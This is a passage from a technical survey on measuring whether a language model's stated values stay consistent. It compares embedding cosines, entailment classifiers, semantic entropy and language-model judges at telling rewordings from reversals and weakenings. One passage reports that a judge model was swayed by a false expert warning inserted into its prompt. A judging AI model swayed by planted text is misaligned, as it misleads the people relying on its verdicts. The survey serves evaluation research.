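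For pairs that people rated below 0.2, the negation was closer to the first sentence than the partner was in 99% of cases, which is defensible because the partner had little to do with the first sentence. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Even for the best rewordings, rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in only 77% of cases. An evaluator who relied on these encoders to tell a good rewording from a reversal would often rank the reversal as closer.

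One of Cao's examples compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a pair that people rated 0.96 for similarity. For eight of nine encoders, the first sentence had a higher cosine with its own negation than with the rewording, and for the ninth the two cosines were equal. The encoder gte-base gave 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the rewording.

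Negation is even easier to miss in long sentences. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used an encoder called SONAR to compare a sentence from US federal regulations with two edited versions. The sentence had more than forty words and began by saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96. Changing it to "may not be" gave 0.98, so the negated version scored higher than the one that nearly kept the original meaning.

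The example isn't clear-cut, because "may very well" expresses more confidence than "may", so the near-copy isn't a strictly faithful rewording, and because someone unsure about the funding could accept both "it may be available" and "it may not be available". But the encoder still gave the lower score to the near-copy, which keeps the direction of the original, and both scores are so high that few evaluators would look at either pair again.

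### Training an encoder to notice negation

If encoders place opposites together because of how developers train them, different training should help. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built a dataset called CANNOT for this purpose. Most of its negated pairs match a claim from Wikipedia with a sentence that refutes it. They kept only refutations that share most of their words with the claim (a token Jaccard of at least 0.55). They also wrote a program that adds or removes a negation, turning "I have never been to Paris" into "I have been to Paris". They used a model to paraphrase the original sentences. The dataset has 68,780 pairs, half of them negated and half equivalent.

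The researchers used CANNOT to retrain MPNet, a popular open encoder, and called the result NegMPNet. They tested both models on a collection of translations with deliberate errors. On the collection's sensitivity scale, MPNet scored 0.98 for a completely unrelated translation but only 0.14 for a negation. Retraining raised the negation score to 0.65 and the antonym score from 0.07 to 0.24.

However, sensitivity to a missing adjective or adverb rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. A and D ("I will usually tell users the truth") differ by a single adverb. CANNOT's negation data contain only equivalent and negated pairs, so they include no examples of weakened statements for an encoder to learn from.

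Retraining also lowered the encoder's scores on some other tasks, from 43.1 to 36.1 for finding relevant documents and from 43.7 to 38.5 for grouping texts by subject. Cao avoids this by leaving the encoder unchanged and re-weighting its output. Cao takes example sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation, and measures how much each position in the vector helps to place the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation. The most helpful positions get more weight. The evaluator applies the weights only when negation matters and otherwise uses the original vectors.

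### Hedged sentences

Most encoders are also not very sensitive to how strongly a claim is worded. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) uses the encoder BGE-small to compare several sentences with "Alice's clearance is admin". A confident paraphrase scored 0.90, while versions with "probably", "might" and "reportedly" scored 0.91, 0.92 and 0.92. An explicit warning that nobody had verified the claim lowered the score to 0.73. An evaluator using this encoder would probably notice a long disclaimer but not a change from "will" to "may".

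*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) relied on cosine similarity's insensitivity to changes in certainty. The researchers had language models rewrite scientific findings to sound more or less certain, and used cosine similarity to check that the content had otherwise stayed the same. The median cosine between the original and rewritten sentences was close to 1. An evaluator looking for weakened commitments, however, needs a measure that reacts to these edits.

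Truong and colleagues tried to make an encoder sensitive to both negation and hedging. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of many ordinary sentences. After removing versions that differed too much from the original, they had about 31,000 sentences and 248,000 training examples. This dataset is called HedgeTriple, and the version of MPNet retrained on it is called HedgeMPNet. The table gives cosine similarities to the sentence "Global warming is real."

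| Claim in the compared sentence | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| That global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| That the evidence for it is insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| That it is beyond doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before retraining, the sentence calling global warming a hoax had the embedding closest to that of "Global warming is real". After retraining, the sentence that agreed was much closer than the one that denied it.

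The researchers also tested the encoder on two collections of sentence pairs. On CANNOT, the correlation between its cosines and the correct scores rose from 0.35 to 0.56. NegMPNet reached 0.69, but its training data included part of the same dataset. The other collection, M3-Counterfactual, contains hand-edited biomedical statements. A negated statement should score −1, a version claiming that there is no evidence should score 0, and a version with an added "might" or "certainly" should score 1. On this collection, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.47.

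These results are promising for detecting reversals, but not for detecting weakenings. Each training example contained an original sentence, a hedged version as the match and a negated version as the mismatch. In one of the researchers' examples, these are "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school". Training pulls the first two together and pushes the third away. In our example sentences, it would move C away from A but move E ("I may tell users the truth") towards A. M3-Counterfactual treats the same mistake as correct, because it gives hedged statements the highest possible score.

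Some of the hedges are strong. The list of words that GPT-3.5 had to use in the sentences includes "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible", and sentences containing them counted as matches if they passed the filter. "It is unlikely that I will tell users the truth" is closer to C than to A.

The choice suited the researchers' goal of stopping encoders from confusing negation with agreement. They acknowledge that none of their tests explicitly measures hedging. To detect weakened statements, an evaluator would need training data that ranks faithful rewordings above hedged sentences and hedged sentences above negated ones.

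### Training an encoder to follow a stance

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding arguments for or against a claim. Each query combines an instruction, such as "Find arguments supporting", with the claim. The encoder embeds the query and every available argument, and the software returns the arguments with the highest cosine similarity to the query.

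The instruction had little effect on untuned encoders. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the arguments returned were about the right claim but on the wrong side. The researchers then trained the encoder on triplets of a query, an argument on the correct side and an argument about the same claim on the wrong side. This cut the stance error on held-out data to 2%.

The improvement came with more errors of another kind. On another set of arguments, written by GPT-5, the share that were matched to the correct side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. For a smaller encoder, Instructor-XL, it rose from 7.5% to 22.6%. The researchers call this *topical collapse*. In an evaluation of stated values, the equivalent error would be to treat support for kindness as support for honesty.

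To find out what had changed, they deleted one word at a time from the query and recorded the effect on its cosine with an argument:

$$\Delta_w(Q, D) = \mathrm{sim}(Q \setminus \{w\}, D) - \mathrm{sim}(Q, D)$$

Here *Q* is the query, *D* is the argument and *w* is the deleted word. If the argument takes the side opposite to the one the query asks for, deleting a stance word such as "supporting" from the query should raise the cosine, because the query no longer specifies a side. Training made the Qwen encoder more sensitive to stance in this way. Before training, deleting stance words raised the cosine for wrong-side arguments by an average of only 0.036. After training, it raised the cosine for those arguments by 0.238 and lowered it by 0.199 for arguments on the correct side.

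The researchers also added up the absolute values of all the changes and calculated what share came from words in the claim. This share fell from 75% to 64%, which fits the rise in off-topic results. Deleting a word can leave a query ungrammatical, so part of each change may be unrelated to meaning. An evaluator can still use the test as a quick check on any encoder. If deleting "not" from C barely changes its cosine with A, the encoder is unsuitable for detecting reversals.

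More varied training reduced the problem for Qwen, the largest encoder. The researchers added arguments about other claims and had a language model write counterarguments that kept most of the original wording but no longer related to the claim. On a separate test set, Qwen's off-topic share fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. The smaller encoders regained some sensitivity to topic but became worse at identifying stance. Instructor-XL's stance error rose from 17.5% to 31.4%.

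Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which processes the query and argument together, didn't solve the problem either. Using it to reorder the untuned encoder's results only reduced the stance error from 39.7% to 38.5%, and using it on the tuned encoder's results raised the error from 2% to 35.3%. The reranker had no training on stance, which suggests that training matters more here than processing both texts together.

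### The encoders of 2026

Moghadasi tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026, including Microsoft's Harrier and version 5 of Jina's encoders, on short texts labeled as positive or negative. Moghadasi checked separately whether a simple classifier can predict the label from the embedding, and how much higher the average cosine is for pairs with the same label than for pairs with different labels.

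Classifiers have become much better at the task. Their accuracy on one of the two datasets was 77.4% with the 2021 encoder MiniLM, 90.8% with Harrier-0.6B and 91.3% with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The gap in cosine hardly changed, ranging from 0.003 to 0.064 across all encoders and both datasets. An encoder from 2024 had the largest gap, and Harrier-0.6B had a gap of only 0.034 on the same dataset.

These small gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Each average covers pairs of sentences that may share only their label, so a large gap would be surprising. Even topic, which this kind of training is supposed to capture, produced gaps of only 0.02 to 0.08. But other measurements support the same conclusion. When Moghadasi used cosine to find sentences with the same sentiment as a given one, Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.3 out of 100, not far above the 54.4 of a method based on fixed word vectors.

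A text's sentiment can also differ from its position. "Sadly, the death penalty is necessary" is negative in tone but supports the death penalty. Moghadasi's closest test to stated values used posts labeled by their stance on climate change. The gap for Harrier-0.6B was 0.026, and a classifier beat always guessing the most common stance by only 10.7 points. The study left out encoders with more than 4 billion parameters, but Sparacino and colleagues' results with an untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen encoder show that size alone doesn't fix the problem.

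The embeddings contain information that the cosine largely ignores, so Moghadasi trained a small network on 4,000 labeled sentences to extract it. For Harrier-0.6B, this raised the gap from 0.034 to 0.512. It also cut the correlation between the encoder's scores and human similarity ratings from 0.83 to 0.42, because the new vectors represented little besides sentiment. Joining the old and new vectors brought the correlation back to 0.78. An evaluator could apply the same method using sentences labeled as for or against a value, although nobody has shown that it works as well for stance as for sentiment.

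### Why a cosine has no natural cut-off

An evaluator has to choose a cosine threshold above which two answers count as the same, and the training loss doesn't provide one. Adding the same amount to every cosine in the loss formula multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore determines which pairs should score higher than others, but not what any score should be.

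The temperature affects how far apart the scores need to be. Training for the encoder E5 used a temperature of 0.01, which gives a partner that scores 0.05 above another text *e*⁵, or about 148, times as much weight. Such small differences are enough to achieve a low loss, so nearly all of an encoder's cosines can fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale.

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six popular encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs with human ratings. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% depending on the encoder, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs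 at 0.8 or higher.

If an evaluator switches encoders but keeps the threshold, a model's values could therefore appear much more or less stable. An average cosine of 0.9 in one published study and 0.8 in another does not show which model was more consistent unless both studies used the same encoder on similar texts. Developers nevertheless build fixed thresholds into software, a practice that *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits.

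A threshold that works for one task may not work for another, even with the same encoder. Kersting and colleagues used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, to detect both unsupported answers about federal regulations and new material in books. The best threshold was 0.20 for the regulations and 0.42 for sentences from the books.

Tacheny converts each encoder's cosines to the human scale with an increasing function fitted on pairs that people have rated. Before this calibration, people had also given high ratings, of at least 0.8, to only 29 to 73% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. After it, the share was 79 to 86%. The calibrated scores were less accurate on two other datasets, probably because their raters had followed different instructions. An evaluator of stated values would therefore need ratings of whether two answers make the same commitment,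 rather than ratings of general similarity.

Even with suitable ratings, calibrating similarity scores with an increasing function never reverses the order of two pairs. If an encoder places A closer to C than to B, the calibrated scores will not show A as more similar to B than to C.

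## Measures that test entailment

Cosine similarity gives a single number for how close two answers are, regardless of their order. It can't show that one answer follows from the other, or that the two can't both be true. *Natural language inference* (NLI) classifiers are trained to detect these relations. They predict whether one text, the *premise*, implies another, the *hypothesis* (*entailment*), rules it out (*contradiction*) or does neither (*neutral*). Two answers that commit a speaker to the same thing should each imply the other, so entailment in both directions is closer to semantic equivalence than similarity is.

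### How an NLI classifier works

*An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the three labels with the premise "A person on a horse jumps over an airplane". The premise entails that a person is outdoors on a horse, contradicts that a person is ordering an omelette at a diner, and is neutral about whether the person is training the horse for a competition.

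Classifiers learn the labels from large collections of examples. Two widely used ones are SNLI, with about 569,000 pairs based on image captions, and MNLI, with about 432,000 pairs from ten genres that include fiction and conversation. A trained classifier works in three steps:

1. The software joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker between them.
2. A language model such as DeBERTa processes the whole sequence, so the vector for each token can depend on the words of both texts.
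3. A final layer converts the result into three probabilities, *e* for entailment, *n* for neutral and *c* for contradiction, which add up to 1.

An entailment classifier processes both answers together, so it can compare "will" in one directly with "may" in the other. An encoder that processes each text separately can't do this. Swapping the premise and hypothesis can change the probabilities, as it should, because entailment has a direction.

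The labels reflect what people accept as an inference, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. In one SNLI pair, the statement that a jet has landed is labeled as entailing that the jet is not moving, although it could still be taxiing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this approach "entailment by democracy" and contrasts it with the textbook definition, which requires that the hypothesis be true whenever the premise is.

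### Turning the probabilities into a score

For two answers *x* and *y*, let *e*(*x* → *y*) be the probability that *x* entails *y*. *Bidirectional entailment* counts the answers as equivalent only if the classifier's label is "entailment" in both directions. An evaluator who wants a graded score can take the lower of the two probabilities:

$$f_{\min}(x, y) = \min\big(e(x \to y),\; e(y \to x)\big)$$

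Another option is to score agreement as the absence of contradiction:

$$f_{\mathrm{con}}(x, y) = 1 - \max\big(c(x \to y),\; c(y \to x)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that A ("I will tell users the truth") entails D ("I will usually tell users the truth"), 0.10 that D entails A, and 0.02 for contradiction in either direction. The minimum of the two entailment probabilities is 0.10, which indicates that the answers are not equivalent. The contradiction score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, which indicates almost perfect agreement. A better classifier wouldn't make the contradiction score detect the difference, because A and D can both be true.

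Averaging the two entailment probabilities gives 0.53, which is hard to interpret because uncertain predictions of about 0.5 in both directions would give the same average.

Consistency scores can differ greatly depending on whether a measure counts entailments or contradictions. In the study by Raj and colleagues, GPT-3's answers scored 42.5 out of 100 for entailment and 11.3 for contradiction, so treating every pair without a contradiction as consistent would give 88.7. The entailment score also correlated more strongly with human judgments of consistency (0.70) than the contradiction score did (−0.28).

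Scoring by contradiction alone suits some tasks. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) found that it worked best among the methods they tested for checking a summary directly against its source. It suits summaries because they are supposed to leave things out, but an answer that leaves out part of a commitment has weakened it.

### The logic of the six sentences

The table shows how A relates to the other example sentences. These are logical relations, which a classifier may or may not detect.

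| | Sentence | Does A imply it? | Does it imply A? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | "Everyone who asks me gets an honest answer." | Yes | Yes | Faithful rewording |
| C | "I will not tell users the truth." | No, contradicts it | No, contradicts it | Reversal |
| D | "I will usually tell users the truth." | Yes | No | Weakening |
| E | "I may tell users the truth." | Yes | No | Weakening |
| F | "I will tell users the truth unless it upsets them." | Yes | No | Weakening |

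Someone who always tells the truth also usually tells it, possibly tells it, and tells it whenever it upsets nobody, but none of these weaker statements implies that the person always tells the truth. When entailment holds in only one direction, the implied sentence is the weaker one, so testing both directions shows which answer states the weaker commitment. A symmetric score can't show this because it ignores the order of the two answers. The minimum of the two entailment probabilities is also symmetric, so an evaluator who wants to know the direction of a change has to keep both.

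Comparing the weaker answers with each other gives a partial ranking. D implies E, so A, D and E form a series from strongest to weakest. D and F don't imply each other. A speaker who follows F might seldom tell the truth to users who are easily upset, while one who follows D might make exceptions for other reasons. Entailment therefore leaves D and F unranked, which is reasonable because either could be worse, depending on the user.

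The table takes the sentences literally. In conversation, "usually" suggests "not always", and "unless it upsets them" suggests that the speaker withholds the truth from anyone it would upset. If these suggestions count as part of the meaning, A no longer implies D or F. E has a similar problem, because A implies that telling the truth is possible but does not imply that it is permitted. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes that some NLI labels depend on what a sentence suggests, so a classifier may return "neutral" or even "contradiction" where the table has "yes".

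One-way entailment can also come from detail that doesn't change the commitment. "I will tell users the truth because trust matters" implies A but isn't implied by it, even though both express the same commitment to honesty. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticises bidirectional entailment for this reason. In one of its examples, two correct descriptions of mammals fail the test because only one adds "like humans and dogs". Those extra words are harmless, but in a stated value they may be an exception, so it makes sense to run the bidirectional test and then check whether the extra words change the commitment.

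Testing entailment in both directions would also help detect answers that become firmer. *From 'May' to 'Is'* describes language models repeatedly paraphrasing medical reports that contained 4.84 hedging words per 100 words. The statements gradually became more certain, while similarity scores stayed high and stable. If the last version entails the first but not the reverse, the text has become stronger.

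### Semantic entropy

Evaluators often have ten or more answers to compare. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses bidirectional entailment to sort answers into groups that share a meaning. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The new answer joins a group if the two answers entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none.

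*Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If group *k* has probability *p*ₖ, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all answers share a meaning and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues describe a model that answers a question about France's capital with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

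Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore also use a discrete version, in which *p*ₖ is simply the share of sampled answers in group *k*. Suppose six of ten answers are equivalent to A, three to D and one to C. The entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

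If three answers instead reversed the commitment and only one weakened it, the entropy would still be 0.90. Semantic entropy measures how often the meaning changes but doesn't distinguish reversals from weakenings, so an evaluator also has to inspect the groups.

A related method, kernel language entropy, keeps more of this information. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes it as scoring each pair of answers in both directions, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and adding the two scores. If the labels are correct, A and B get 2, A and D get 1.5, two unrelated sentences get 1, and A and C get 0. This is the order an evaluator wants, but the sum again doesn't show which answer is weaker.

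Small samples make estimates of semantic entropy too low on average, because they miss rare answers. If a model reverses its position in 5% of answers, ten answers will contain no reversal about 60% of the time. McCabe and colleagues adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. They compared estimates from ten answers with a reference value based on 100. The correction reduced the error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

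These methods were built to detect wrong answers, and there is good evidence that they help. Farquhar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. This means a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.69. Neither figure measures how well semantic entropy detects changes in stated values, which often aren't correct or incorrect.

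### How well the groups match people's judgments

Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 samples by hand for each of two sets of factual questions. The entailment test was correct for 92.7% of the samples in one set and about 95% in the other. Accuracy fell to 61% when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, because many answers were then nonsensical combinations of words.

McCabe and colleagues used questions with more than one right answer, such as naming a continent. GPT-4o-mini answered each of 131 questions 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person about whether two answers meant the same thing. The embedding row gives the best result among several settings, and the best setting had to be chosen separately for each column.

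| Method | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, NLI classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The advantage over embeddings is modest, and on the first kind of question the embeddings did slightly better than the NLI classifier by two other measures of agreement. But the questions asked for a word or a short phrase, so the answers mostly differed in what they named, such as Asia or Europe. Embeddings distinguish these fairly well but are much worse at distinguishing "will" from "will not", so results on these short-answer questions probably understate the benefit of entailment for stated values. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with distances between embeddings, and using it on values would risk grouping A with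 C again.

The grouping also depends on the order of the answers, because a classifier's judgments, unlike true equivalence, aren't always transitive. The classifier may label "always" equivalent to "nearly always", and "nearly always" equivalent to "usually", but not "always" equivalent to "usually". Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on order and report that it caused no noticeable problem for factual answers. An evaluator with only ten answers can test every pair and look for such conflicts.

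Some versions use a looser rule. For short claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They did this because DeBERTa missed some true matches. This rule would put example sentences D, E and F in the same group as A, so the measure would miss every weakening.

The strict rule can also separate answers that mean nearly the same thing. In one of their examples, a model gave the launch of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The strict rule put these in separate groups and so rated the model as uncertain, although the difference hardly mattered. An evaluator of stated values should generally still prefer the strict rule, because a person can review false alarms but won't see a weakened statement that a loose rule has grouped with the original.

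### Negation

An NLI classifier can learn to handle negation only if the correct labels in its training examples depend on it. Hossain and colleagues found that 1.2% of the sentences in SNLI contain a negation, compared with 27 to 30% in conversations. MNLI is closer to conversations, at 22.6%. They also examined 100 pairs with a negation from each collection and found that removing the negation would not change the correct label in 48% of the SNLI pairs, 52% of the MNLI pairs and 76% of the pairs from RTE, a smaller collection. A classifier can therefore ignore many negations and still score well.

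To test this, they took 500 pairs from each collection and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. The classifier RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, labeled 87.9% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly but only 66.7% of the new ones. A second RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, dropped from 91.6% to 51.9%, below the 56.5% it would get by always guessing the most common label. Adding 70% of the new pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the rest from 52.0% to 75.3% for SNLI, but only from 64.0% to 67.3% for MNLI.

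The errors can go in either direction. Hossain and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that words such as "not" and "never" strongly indicate contradiction in the training data, and that adding negation words to hypotheses could make classifiers fail on nearly all entailed and neutral pairs. "I will not lie to users" is close in meaning to A, but a classifier that relies on negation words might label the pair a contradiction and falsely indicate a reversal.

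Negation can also reverse the direction of entailment. "I will help everyone" implies "I will help children", but "I will not help everyone" doesn't imply "I will not help children". *ScoNe* (2023) reports that BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI failed on a test set of such reversals and succeeded only after further training on similar examples. Without that training, a classifier could pick the wrong answer as the weaker one.

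These results are several years old, but evaluators still use the same kind of classifier. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed semantic entropy with a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI when comparing automatic measures with ratings from 2,976 people.

### Edits that change the meaning

Even with these weaknesses, NLI classifiers can be much better than similarity measures at distinguishing a reworded sentence from one whose meaning has changed. Chen and Eger tested this by comparing a reference sentence with a paraphrase and with an altered sentence, which stayed close to the reference but changed its meaning. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase replaced "economies" with "markets", while an altered sentence could replace "will" with "won't". Other alterations changed a number, a name or a pronoun. A measure passed if it rated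 the paraphrase as closer to the reference than the altered sentence was.

| Measure | Correct on edits that change the meaning | Correlation with ratings of translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27% | 0.38 |
| BERTScore | 61% | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 80% | 0.71 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 92% | 0.45 |
| NLI, DeBERTa | 92% | 0.44 |

BLEU was right less often than the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the altered sentence the higher score. The NLI scores, which averaged the entailment probability over both directions, were right more than 90% of the time for several kinds of edit, including negation. They were worse at predicting how people rate translations, probably in part because those ratings also depend on fluency. When the edits scrambled word order or added spelling mistakes, the NLI scores did little better than chance.

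The high accuracy on negation and the findings of Hossain and colleagues come from different tasks, so they need not conflict. Chen and Eger only required the classifier to score the paraphrase higher than the negated sentence. Hossain and colleagues required the correct label for each pair, including pairs with a negation in both sentences. A classifier may reliably rank the paraphrase above the negated sentence and still mislabel one of them, so an evaluator can trust its ranking more than its labels.

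Combining the two kinds of measure worked better than using either alone. Chen and Eger rescaled an NLI score *N* and an ordinary measure *M* from 0 to 1 and computed the weighted average *wN* + (1 − *w*)*M*. With a weight of 0.2 on the NLI score, BERTScore's accuracy on the altered sentences rose by about 24%, and its correlation with people's ratings rose by about 4%. Such a small weight could be a mistake for stated values, because a high similarity score would outweigh a clear failure of entailment. The edits included no changes from "will" to "may", so the experiment does not show how well NLI classifiers recognise weakening.

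### Modals and hedges

Recent studies of inference with modal words have tested general language models, so their results apply most directly to entailment tests that prompt such a model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Most favored the same answer, yes or no, whatever the kind of inference. If A implies D but D does not imply A, a model that always answers yes would get the first inference right and the second wrong, and so treat A and D as equivalent.

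Models can also fail to recognise that a strong obligation implies a weaker statement. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the premise "You must follow the rules of the game" and the conclusion "You can choose to follow the rules of the game". The paper counts the inference as valid, but all five models it lists for this example, including GPT-4o, rejected it. Many people might reject it too, because "can choose to" suggests that breaking the rules is also allowed. If a classifier similarly rejects the inference between A and E, it finds no entailment in either direction, and the evaluator can't tell which answer is weaker.

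Some models rely more on the modal word than on how the sentence uses it. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) had models classify whether sentences express an obligation. Most models labeled fewer than 20% of everyday sentences as obligations when the sentences lacked words like "must" or "should", and many more when those words were added.

Evaluators can check for these problems before relying on a classifier by writing short pairs of sentences that differ only in "will", "should", "may" or an "unless" clause, and running each pair in both directions. A classifier that always returns "entailment" would get a perfect score if they tested only the direction in which entailment holds.

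### Long answers and missing context

One answer implies another only if it implies every claim the other makes, so the test becomes harder to pass as answers get longer. Suppose two equivalent answers each contain ten claims, and a classifier has a 90% chance of recognising that the first answer implies any given claim in the second. If its errors are independent, it recognises all ten only about 35% of the time. The classifier will usually label two long replies neutral if they take the same position but give different reasons. This may be one reason Krishnappa and colleagues found mostly neutral labels.

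Many NLI classifiers also have a length limit, often 512 tokens for both texts together. Software commonly drops the excess, sometimes without a warning. If F's exception comes at the end of a long reply, the classifier may process only "I will tell users the truth" and find no difference from A. Counting the tokens in advance shows whether any text will be dropped.

Much of a short answer's meaning is in the question. "Paris" on its own doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France, so Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before running the classifier. McCabe and colleagues left the question out for their full-sentence answers.

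When prompts are reworded, the evaluator should pair each answer with the question it responds to. If one prompt asks whether lying is acceptable and another asks whether it is unacceptable, pairing both answers with the first question would make a consistent model seem to contradict itself. The evaluator can also avoid this by rewriting each answer as a full statement, such as "Lying is unacceptable".

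### Splitting answers into single claims

Evaluators can handle long answers by splitting them into claims and testing each claim separately. Farquhar and colleagues did this with biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4:

1. A language model listed every factual claim in the biography as a separate sentence, for a total of 150 claims.
2. For each claim, it wrote six questions that the claim could answer.
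3. GPT-4 answered each question three more times.
4. The software computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions.

The researchers agreed with how the model had split the text in every case. Most errors came from the second step, because some questions missed the point of the claim. An evaluator who compares two existing answers can skip the last three steps and test directly whether one answer implies each claim in the other. If *y* contains the claims *h*₁ to *h*ₘ, the score for one direction is

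$$S(x \to y) = \min_{k}\; e(x \to h_k)$$

The evaluator then splits *x* and repeats the test in the other direction. The evaluator uses the minimum probability because one reversed claim among ten would lower an average by only about 0.1. The claim with the lowest probability also shows a reviewer where the answers differ.

Suppose one answer is "Honesty matters to me, and I will tell users the truth", and the other is "Honesty matters to me, and I will tell users the truth unless it upsets them". The second answer implies that honesty matters to the model, but not that the model will tell users the truth in every case, so the evaluator can see that the commitment to telling the truth is the part that weakened.

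Splitting an answer into claims can remove conditions that change its meaning. If the software divides F into "I will tell users the truth" and "The truth upsets some users", the first claim is identical to A and the exception has disappeared. Each claim has to keep its conditions, hedges and source. The source matters because models often present arguments for both sides. Shortening "Critics say that lying can be kind" to "Lying can be kind" would wrongly attribute the critics' view to the model. Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt for extracting factual claims, so an evaluator of values would have to rewrite it to extract what the answer favours, opposes or promises.

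More comparisons produce more false alarms. Comparing every claim in one ten-claim answer with every claim in another takes 100 tests. If the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of them, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 87%. Comparing only claims on the same topic reduces the number of tests, and a person can check the few contradictions that remain.

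## Asking a language model to compare two answers

An entailment classifier returns one of three fixed labels, while a *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that follows instructions in ordinary words. An evaluator can tell the judge that an added "unless" counts as a change and that a new reason does not. But the judge's verdicts also depend on how the evaluator phrases those instructions.

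### What the judge receives

The judge's prompt contains the question, both answers, a *rubric* that explains how to compare them, and the required output format. If the two answers respond to different wordings of the question, the prompt should include both wordings. The output can be a single word or number, or a short JSON record. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) asked for a record with a score and a written justification, so that software could process the score and people could check the reasoning.

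The prompt should leave out which model wrote the answers and whether another measure has already flagged them. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges checked whether a program had moved a database correctly, and one judge's prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved but still failed the run, scoring it 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning.

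Evaluators usually call the judge several times for each pair. Swapping the two answers should not change the verdict, because equivalence doesn't depend on order. Repeating an identical call shows how much verdicts vary by chance. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts five times at a temperature near zero and got matching scores 89.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.89 near zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

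### A yes-or-no question

The simplest design is to ask a model whether two answers mean the same thing and accept only "yes" or "no". *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested three versions of this question on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The versions differed only in the phrase describing a match.

| The sentences are … | Different meanings accepted as a match | Rewordings rejected |
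|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% |

In an evaluation of stated values, a judge that wrongly accepts a pair of answers hides a change, and one that wrongly rejects a pair reports a change that didn't happen. "Semantically equivalent" is the right standard, but a judge prompted with that wording would make a consistent model look unstable. It rejected 35% of even the simplest rewordings, which include pairs as close as "20 km" and "20 kilometers". Some of its other rejections may have been correct, because they involved news sentences simplified for language learners, and simplifying can remove details.

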